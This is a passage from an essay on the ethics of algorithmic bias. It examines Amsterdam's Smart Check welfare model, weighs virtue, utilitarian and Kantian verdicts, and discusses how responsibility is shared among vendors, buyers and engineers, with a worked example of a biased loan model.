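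Prudence mattered most just after the reweighting. The team knew that the project would end unless it could remove the bias, and people are most tempted to accept the first encouraging figure when they are under that kind of pressure. De Koning said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process". The result was fair by one measure and for one kind of difference, and justice required the team to check other measures and differences too. The city's bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children, so the team could not have seen that the correction had made things worse for parents.

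The city was more honest than most governments. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the model's code and documents, the city complied at once, and it later ran the reporters' tests on data it could not legally hand over. Its staff also accepted pilot results that spoiled years of their work. Elected councillors had more reason to complain, because they heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

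The city has since been less honest in the public register. The entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. But it still includes the city's claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judges applications better than a staff member can. Adding a sentence about what happened next would take a few minutes, so this is a good example of the small daily choices that Bezuidenhout and Ratti have in mind.

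### Knowing when to stop correcting

Practical wisdom can include recognizing that another correction is unlikely to help, even though a virtue ethicist might expect a conscientious team to keep correcting the model until it is fair.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave a bias against, say, migrant women, and that fixing this could leave one against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Simple arithmetic supports him. Two sexes, two nationality groups, parents and non-parents, and four age bands make 32 combinations, so 1,600 applicants would average 50 per combination. If the model wrongly flags 10% of them, each combination has about five mistakes. The team can't tell whether a group with seven is unlucky or badly treated, so it would be correcting noise if it adjusted the model for that difference.

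There were two other reasons to stop. Part of the problem was probably in the labels, which changing the weights could not fix. And the model was meant to spare people needless investigations, so there was little point in perfecting its fairness if it didn't do that.

As a middle course, the city could have run Smart Check silently for another year, comparing it with caseworkers while acting only on the caseworkers' decisions. This would have met de Koning's wish for more evidence without exposing applicants to the model's mistakes. It would have been reasonable if the pilot had shown a clear gain in accuracy, but by the reporters' figures it had not, so stopping was the wiser choice.

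The motive is harder to judge. Groot Wassink said that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties "would have rightly criticized" him. The word "rightly" suggests that he thought he would deserve the criticism, though a cynic would see only a politician avoiding blame. A person who cares whether criticism is deserved has at least part of the virtue of responsibility.

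The city was still responsible for bias after it stopped the model, because the first check returned to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but had postponed it several times by June 2025. If it had been as careful with its caseworkers as with the software, it would have checked samples of their decisions and retrained those whose mistakes fell more heavily on some groups.

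### Does virtue ethics give instructions?

An old complaint about virtue ethics is that "do what a good person would do" doesn't help someone who doesn't already know what that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the example of helping a person in obvious need, which a virtue ethicist would do because it is charitable or benevolent. In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse turned such words into rules. Every virtue gives an instruction, such as "do what is honest", and every vice a prohibition, such as "do not do what is cruel". Ordinary language has far more names for vices than for virtues, so there are also rules against being careless, evasive, callous or smug.

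These rules would have settled several questions in Amsterdam. "Do not be evasive" requires the city to update its register, and "Do not be careless" requires the team to check the labels. People can apply both rules without consulting a perfectly virtuous person.

Choosing a fairness measure is harder. The city can't work out from "be just" whether to equalize mistakes among all applicants or among those it flags. Hursthouse replies that applying the rival theories takes judgement too, and accepts that in some dilemmas two virtuous people may choose differently and both act well.

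That may be true of the people choosing, but the applicants bear the consequences. Two equally honest data scientists could select measures that lead the city to investigate different people. Virtue ethics gives neither the authority to make this choice for the city. Council member Elisabeth IJmker made a similar point when she said that questions such as "What is bias?" are "where politics comes in, or ethics". A virtuous developer would probably explain the options to elected representatives and let them choose in public.

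### Does character matter enough?

Some psychologists think that character explains much less of our behaviour than we suppose. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus to give a talk, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those who had been told they were late. If being in a hurry matters this much, an honest developer may act less honestly under pressure to meet a launch date.

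Hurka (2020) explains in *Virtues and vices* that defenders of virtue ethics either dispute the psychology or say that it doesn't affect their philosophical claims. For instance, they can hold that virtue is an ideal few people reach, so experiments on ordinary students don't refute it. This may defend the theory, but it doesn't help a city that has to staff a welfare office with ordinary people.

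A more useful reply is that prudent people know they are weak and plan for it. Before the pilot, the Amsterdam team could have written down how large a gap, and between which groups, would end the project. It could also have agreed that someone who had not built the model would decide. The second happened in effect, since the alderman stopped a project that its manager wanted to continue.

Critics who stress institutions go further, and say that an organization can leave good people unable to act well. Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe describe a case at a Dutch bank in *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI*. An automated system had frozen the account of a woman who had done nothing wrong. She had an Arabic surname and had given money to an Islamic foundation. The employee who took her call doubted that she was a threat and consulted a manager, but was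 told to follow the procedure, tell her that the freeze was related to terrorism and transfer the call. The employee showed care and some fortitude, but neither changed how the bank treated the woman.

Seven of the bank's staff later spent two and a half hours discussing that call with a trained facilitator. They disagreed even about a single virtue, empathy. One thought it was essential in judging whether someone is a criminal, while another wanted to reserve it for cases where the system's output was uncertain. Wilders and colleagues conclude that practical wisdom is partly something a group develops together. This is plausible, but a discussion cannot show that anyone will act differently the next time the system freezes an account.

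Amsterdam's experience gives some support to both sides. The city had plenty of institutional safeguards, but its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved Smart Check without preventing the later problems. The Participation Council gave the right warning but had no power to stop the project. So the city needed people willing to take bad news seriously, and a rule giving the council's objection more force would also have helped.

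Some of the problems were outside the team's control. A city spokesperson said that the national welfare system "creates distrust" and obliges municipalities to punish people, and a data scientist can't change that by being honest and choosing features carefully. Hagendorff himself says that an ethics strategy should address organizational structures as well as individual character, and the critics are right that changing the law might help more applicants than better developers would.

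### The utilitarian verdict

A utilitarian would ignore the money the city had already spent and compare what Smart Check would do next with what caseworkers would do without it. Suppose caseworkers flag 110 of 1,600 applications, the model flags 160, and half of the applications flagged by each need investigating. The model then finds 25 more faulty applications and causes 25 more needless investigations.

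Even if catching an error does more good than a needless investigation does harm, the city doesn't need the model, because it could ask its caseworkers to flag more people. A model that is right no more often than they are can only save them time. If the city's more favourable summary is correct and false positives fell, the utilitarian case for continuing is much stronger, so anyone judging the decision by its outcomes should want to establish whether they did.

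The projected saving of €2.4 million a year is also a poor measure of benefit, because much of it would be money that poor households no longer received. An extra euro usually does more for them than for a city. Keeping 125 people out of debt collection is a better argument, although the city could pursue that more directly by helping applicants fill in the forms correctly.

The consultant Jiahao Chen raised the complaint with the reporters that we hold AI to a higher standard than human beings. Utilitarians would hold both to the same standard and adopt whichever did less harm. By that reasoning, the city was right to drop a model with no clear advantage, but it should also have addressed the caseworkers' bias.

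### The Kantian verdict

A Kantian would object mainly that Smart Check directed suspicion at people who had given no cause for it. A caseworker who sees that an applicant's stated income doesn't match a payslip has a reason to ask about it. The model, however, might raise someone's score because they had claimed benefits before or had several registered addresses. Those facts may correlate with errors in general, but frequent moves are not evidence that a particular person has filled in a form wrongly. The developers chose a model that could show which facts had raised a score, which is better than secrecy but still doesn't give the applicant a good reason for being picked.

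The city can reply that it has to check applications somehow, and that nobody can claim public money while refusing all scrutiny. A Kantian can accept this and still prefer other methods, such as asking about specific inconsistencies or choosing some applications at random. Random checks single nobody out, but they find fewer errors per person checked, so a utilitarian will like them less. Treating everyone alike is not enough either. Until 2007 the city's policy was to visit every applicant's home, which treated applicants equally but must have humiliated many of them.

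The pilot also tested an unproven model on people who needed the money and could hardly decline to take part. The earlier trial avoided this problem because a flag had no consequences. A right to object afterwards is a weak substitute for being able to refuse. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly among the people affected.

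The Kantian objection applies equally to caseworkers who act on hunches, so a Kantian could welcome the end of Smart Check and still be dissatisfied with what replaced it. De Zwart suggested using the city's data instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That model would also make mistakes, and the city would still need limits on its use of personal records. But people flagged by mistake would receive an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

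## Developers who must decide: who has the duty and what they do

Amsterdam built its own model, so the alderman who wanted to stop it could. Most organizations buy or rent their models, so the people who could correct a bias work for different employers. A vendor decides what the model predicts, another firm may supply the data, the buyer sets the cut-off and an employee acts on the score. If the model serves one group badly, each of them can truthfully say that somebody else controls part of the cause, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

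### Who controls which part

Employers have no tools for checking hiring models themselves, so they rely on assurances from vendors, who claim to be neutral, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026). Even if all the companies cooperated fully, none of them could see enough to audit the whole system.

US courts are still working out who is liable. *Operational Agency* (2026) recounts that the judge in the Workday case found it plausible that employers had delegated traditional hiring functions to Workday's software. The EEOC had argued in a brief that a vendor can be liable as the employer's agent. Regulators had also warned employers that they remain liable for the tools they use, so a vendor's liability doesn't release its customers. Sharing moral responsibility doesn't reduce it either. If two nurses each skip the same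 safety check, each is fully at fault.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, and deployers to assign competent staff to oversee them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) finds a gap in these duties, because only providers have an explicit duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Psychologists have found that this tendency also depends on motivation and working conditions. The deployer controls these factors, including whether a loan officer has time to read the file, and the provider can't change them with an on-screen warning.

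These laws mostly address companies, but an engineer who finds a bias still needs to know what to do about it, especially if a manager has decided not to change the model.

### Whoever can prevent the most harm at the least cost

For a consequentialist, the duty belongs to whoever can prevent the most harm with the least burden. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued similarly in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

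Suppose a vendor sells a credit model to 200 lenders. Changing the target variable would cost the vendor $300,000. If each lender instead spent $10,000 adjusting the model's outputs, they would spend a total of $2 million and probably get a worse result. The vendor should therefore make the change. But only the lenders know which borrowers repaid, so they should collect repayment figures by group and send them to the vendor.

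This approach ignores who caused the bias, except where blaming them would make people more careful. It can also reward ignorance, because a vendor that keeps no demographic data can't find a bias cheaply and so seems to escape the duty. A rule consequentialist would prevent this by requiring vendors to collect enough information to test their products.

An engineer who is overruled should compare the likely results of each remaining option. If reporting the finding to the compliance department has a 30% chance of getting the model fixed, and resigning in protest has a 5% chance, the engineer should normally stay and report it. An engineer who resigns also gives up any chance of fixing the next model. Going to a regulator or a journalist makes sense when the harm is serious and the report is likely to stop it.

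This reasoning can justify staying on almost any project, because a replacement might be worse. Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought utilitarians missed something important by treating George's own convictions as just one more item in the calculation. Engineers can also easily misjudge what would happen if they left, because they usually want to keep their salaries.

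### Whoever would otherwise take part in a wrong

Kantians begin with what people do themselves and what they help others do. A person's duty to correct bias extends only as far as their power to change the model. How closely someone is involved also matters. An engineer who writes a report hiding a known disparity is much more directly involved in the wrong than a colleague who maintains the login page.

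An overruled engineer should state the objection to someone who can act on it, and should refuse to say that the model passed a test it failed. Secretly correcting the model would also be wrong, because the engineer would deceive the employer and make decisions about applicants that nobody else could examine.

Kant discussed a similar conflict in *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784). He thought an officer must obey orders on duty but must be free to criticize them in print. A clergyman who could no longer teach his church's doctrine in good conscience would have to resign. By analogy, an engineer may carry out a decision that seems mistaken while openly criticizing it, but should leave if the work itself requires wronging people. Confidentiality agreements often forbid this kind of open criticism, so Kantians have reason to oppose agreements that stop engineers from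 reporting harm to a regulator.

This answer is weak because an engineer can refuse one task, say nothing more and feel innocent while the model keeps harming people. Kant's duty to help others requires the engineer to do more, but it doesn't specify how much.

### Whoever holds the role

Virtue ethicists ask what a good engineer would do, and professional standards provide part of the answer. Griffin, Green and Welie (2024) quote two codes in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*. The Association for Computing Machinery tells its members to fully disclose a system's relevant capabilities and limitations. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers tells its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". By these standards, an overruled engineer should record the disparity in the model's documentation, tell the people who rely on the model, and decline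 to approve it.

People can also learn from their role what to ignore. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagined a railway official who had learned to schedule trains without asking what they carried, and who later said he hadn't known that some were taking Jews to extermination camps. MacIntyre still held the official responsible, because he had accepted a way of working in which he never asked. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) applies MacIntyre's ideas to AI developers, who are central to the business but have little say in its moral decisions. Drawing on earlier studies, it finds that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role but lack a community they can ask to scrutinize their choices.

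A doctor who refuses an improper order can appeal to a licensing body and to colleagues bound by the same rules. Most software engineers have no licence and nobody comparable to appeal to, so a professional code gives them instructions but little protection. The New Atlantis' *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics* replies to an essay by Dominic Burbidge, who presented programming as a practice with its own moral ends. Its title is right about the engineer who is overruled, because good character doesn't give that engineer the power to change a model.

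### Whether developers may impose a correction

The three answers all assume that the model ought to change. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* questions whether people who think so may impose that view on others. Calling a model biased in a regulation, guideline or campaign is a demand that somebody fix it. According to the paper, people may use power or pressure to make this demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Otherwise they are pushing others around, like someone who insists that everybody keep the Sabbath.

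Two people disagree reasonably only if they would still disagree when both had equally good evidence, flawless reasoning and adequate moral motivation. Objections to teaching evolution fail this test because they depend on a mistake or on missing evidence, while disputes about economic equality often pass it.

The paper argues that most accounts of algorithmic bias take a side in those disputes by assuming that inequality is bad in itself. Its example of a model for detecting a diabetic eye disease shows why someone might disagree. Trained staff catch 90% of serious cases. The model catches 97% in an ethnic group M and 100% in everyone else, so every group does better but group M benefits less. An egalitarian will see at least one thing wrong with using the model, while someone who thinks justice requires only a decent minimum for everybody may see nothing wrong. If the model caught only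 89% of serious cases in group M, using it on those patients would be wrong on any reasonable view, because they would get worse care than the staff already provide.

Accounts of bias also tend to overlook the possibility that someone can contribute to an unjust situation without acting wrongly. A family that sells its house at the market price may add to segregation that old laws and other people's racism produced, but it is hard to say that the family has wronged anyone. A bank that uses accurate data about people's finances might be in the same position.

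The paper proposes a narrower definition. A model is biased against a group if and only if

1. it is less accurate for that group than for others,
2. using it violates distributive justice by the most permissive standard that is still reasonable, and
3. nobody could reasonably deny that the violation came about because the model's users shirked their responsibilities.

A lender that refuses a Black applicant and accepts a white one with the same risk profile still counts as biased. The paper argues that even libertarians who oppose laws against private discrimination have no good explanation of why this would be morally acceptable. A lender would probably not count as biased if its model is accurate and refuses more members of a minority because past injustice has left them poorer.

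A good reply to this challenge starts from the paper's own concession that a chief executive who decides her company's model is too biased to use imposes her will on nobody. A bank can therefore correct its own model for reasons that others reject, and an engineer who recommends the correction is trying to persuade the bank. The challenge is stronger against regulators and against a vendor that changes a model without telling its customers.

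A critic might object to the correction on behalf of applicants who lose loans because of it, but the uncorrected model also affects applicants, and those it refuses never agreed that a bank may use any accurate data it likes. Defenders of the paper can rightly say that refusing a loan makes no moral demand on the applicant. The requirement therefore protects companies from other people's demands but does nothing for people subject to the companies' decisions. Because the least demanding view prevails when reasonable people disagree, the requirement usually benefits whoever is already using the model.

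The proposed definition also has a technical fault. In the pretrial example where a court detains only Black defendants, the calibrated score is less accurate for white defendants because it groups them together. Under the first condition, the score would therefore not count as biased against Black defendants. The paper gives regulators a good reason to be careful about what they demand, but its definition would be a poor checklist for engineers.

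### What developers do in practice

Companies have become more organized about fairness. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, many developers had never tested a model for fairness, and those who had tested one often did so on their own initiative or after a scandal. Some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe regular procedures, and some teams now look for likely disparities when they first decide what a model should predict.

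Deng and colleagues also found that developers still lacked training and support from their organizations. Most of the evidence comes from developers' own accounts, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine studies included participants from Asia.

Developers may understand fairness but lack the time to work on it. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries. The practitioners understood that fairness involved more than accuracy, but often put it behind model performance, deadlines and unfinished features. They also documented fairness requirements inconsistently, which makes it hard to show later that a team failed to meet one. Xivuri and Twinomurinzi, in their earlier qualitative study *How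 AI developers can assure algorithmic fairness*, likewise blamed managers' haste, along with a lack of gender and social diversity in development teams.

In 2022, Griffin and her co-authors asked 40 developers where they took, or would take, an ethical problem at work. Twenty-seven of them had been unsure of the right thing to do with a dataset or model in the previous five years.

| Where they would turn | Developers |
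|---|---|
| Trusted colleagues or team members | 15 |
| Their manager, or someone higher up | 11 |
| Nowhere | 9 |
| Friends and family | 5 |
| The community the system affects | 1 |
| A code of ethics | 0 |

The last row is awkward for anyone who wants professional codes to guide developers. One roboticist told Griffin and colleagues that nobody asks about ethics while developers are building a system, but that people come back to them if there are complaints.

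Telling developers they are responsible may change what they intend to do. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *‘It wasn’t me’*, ran an online experiment with 263 programmers living in the United States. One text said that leading experts think programmers share responsibility for fairness, while the other said that experts think programmers should stick to technical work and leave fairness to others. Participants then rated statements about correcting bias from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with these average results.

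| Participants | Told they were not responsible | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.72 | 5.36 |
| Less favourable to equality between groups | 3.71 | 5.02 |
| More favourable to equality between groups | 5.61 | 5.70 |

The text made a large difference to the programmers who were less keen on equality and almost none to the others. But no group read a neutral text, so one text may have raised people's intentions or the other may have lowered them. One of the statements also included preventing "further harm to marginalized groups", almost the same words as in the text about responsibility, so some participants may have repeated what they had just read. Nobody checked whether the participants later corrected a model.

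Developers also differ over what accountability means. Schmidt, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 of them for *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism?*. Those who thought mainly about consequences tended to see accountability as a way of controlling quality, while those who thought mainly about duties tended to see it as a virtue that they and their systems had to live up to. A sample of 17 can't show how common either attitude is, but the interviews suggest that when a manager asks a team to "be accountable", one developer may respond with test results and another with a moral objection.

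Making individuals feel more responsible can have drawbacks. Schmidt's dissertation *Algorithmic Accountability* (2025) reports a survey in which developers were less satisfied with their jobs and less sure of their role when their own view of their accountability didn't match what others expected. Bartsch, Lother and colleagues (2024) studied open-source developers in *The Origin and Opportunities of Developers’ Perceived Code Accountability* and found that feeling accountable was associated with better code but discouraged people from taking part. A company that wants careful engineers should therefore tell each of them exactly what they are responsible for and give them the authority to carry it out.

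### Correcting a model that someone else controls

Buyers often have no access to a vendor's model and can only adjust its outputs. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested what such adjustments achieve, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. Colleges buy software that predicts which students are likely to drop out, and advisers contact the students it flags. The researchers couldn't experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a similar one. They applied six published correction methods, adapted to work without access to the model's inner workings, and tested the results on 42,138 records set aside for testing.

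The methods moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. Size was a bad guide at this college, where international students were fewer than domestic ones but the model predicted that they would do best. The methods also worked poorly for very small groups, such as the 154 students in the unknown-gender category, which combined non-binary students with people whose records were incomplete.

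McConvey and colleagues call the result "fairness theatre", meaning that the figures on the college's dashboard converge while the errors students experience stay the same or get worse. An adviser sees a list of names rather than a fairness measure, and a struggling student left off the list gets no call. The study covers one college and a substitute model, so the size of the effects may not carry over to other systems. Even so, a buyer that can adjust only the outputs should check whom each adjustment helps before announcing that the gap has closed. It should also ask for more access when it next negotiates the contract, though a single college may have little bargaining power.

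### One decision

Suppose an engineer at a bank finds that its loan model accepts 80% of good borrowers in group A and 40% of those in group B. The bank rents the model from a vendor and controls only the cut-offs.

She needs to know the cause before she recommends anything. The model predicts that 30% of B's low scorers would repay, but the bank has never lent to them. She asks the vendor what the model was trained to predict and which records it lacks. She also proposes a trial in which the bank lends to 50 of B's low scorers, chosen at random. About 15 will repay if the score is right, compared with about 30 if their true repayment rate is 60%, and 50 loans are usually enough to tell these two rates apart.

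If the score is right, the trial also leaves about 35 people with debts they can't pay. A utilitarian could accept this if the loans are small and the information will improve thousands of later decisions. A Kantian would want the bank to tell the borrowers that it is testing the score and how likely it thinks they are to repay. A decent lender would also agree in advance to be lenient with those who default. The bank can do all of this, so the theories don't yet conflict.

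If 30 people repay, the vendor should repair the score, and until then the bank should use the repayment rate from the trial. If only 16 repay, the score is about right, and the gap reflects real differences in people's finances. The vendor could use records of rent payments to identify many of the good borrowers, but it needs a year to add them, so the engineer has to recommend something for that year.

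The bank could close the gap at once by refusing good borrowers in A, which none of the theories supports. It could also lend to some of B's low scorers at random. Low scorers in both groups repay 30% of the time, so a utilitarian would find such loans worthwhile in either group only if a repaid loan does more than 2.3 times as much good as a default does harm. A utilitarian has a reason to favour B only if loans do more good there, perhaps because families in B have less wealth. If a repaid loan does three times as much good as a default does harm in B, but only twice as much in A, the utilitarian will recommend random loans to low scorers in B but not to those in A.

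The theories diverge here over the means. A low scorer in group A is as likely to repay as one in group B, but the bank would refuse the applicant from A because of their group. The utilitarian has already counted this loss and found it smaller than the gain. A Kantian will say that the bank owes this applicant a reason, and that an average for other people isn't a good one, since the applicant may be poorer than most of group B. A virtue ethicist will ask whether the bank intends to support the new borrowers or only to improve its figures.

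The bank can narrow the disagreement by offering the random loans to low scorers with little wealth, regardless of group. The utilitarian loses little, because wealth is a better guide than group to how much good a loan does. The Kantian can explain the rule to everyone it affects. The rule is also safer under US law than one based on group. The disagreement remains if the bank has no information about wealth.

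The theories mostly agree in practice about disclosure. The bank should publish the rule and tell each borrower that about seven in ten people with similar scores default. Some will then decide not to borrow, which is a good reason to tell them. The engineer shouldn't change the cut-off secretly. A Kantian and a virtue ethicist would reject a secret change as dishonest, and a utilitarian would usually reject it because of the damage if people found out.

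She also lacks the authority to choose between the bank's money and the interests of two groups of applicants. Her job is to set out the options honestly, and the executives who answer for the bank's lending should decide. They don't need everyone's agreement to adopt the random loans, but a regulator would need a stronger justification to force every bank to do the same.

If the executives reject the random loans and also refuse to pay for the rent records, the theories now give the engineer different advice. A utilitarian would have her do whatever is most likely to work, perhaps persuading the vendor to add the records for all its customers. A Kantian would let her keep her job but not sign a report saying that the bank had found no fairer alternative, because she knows of one. By the standards of her role, she should describe the disparity in the model's documentation and ask another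 qualified engineer to check her judgement. If the trial had shown the score to be wrong, she would have a much stronger reason to stop working on it, because she would be helping the bank knowingly treat reliable people as bad risks.
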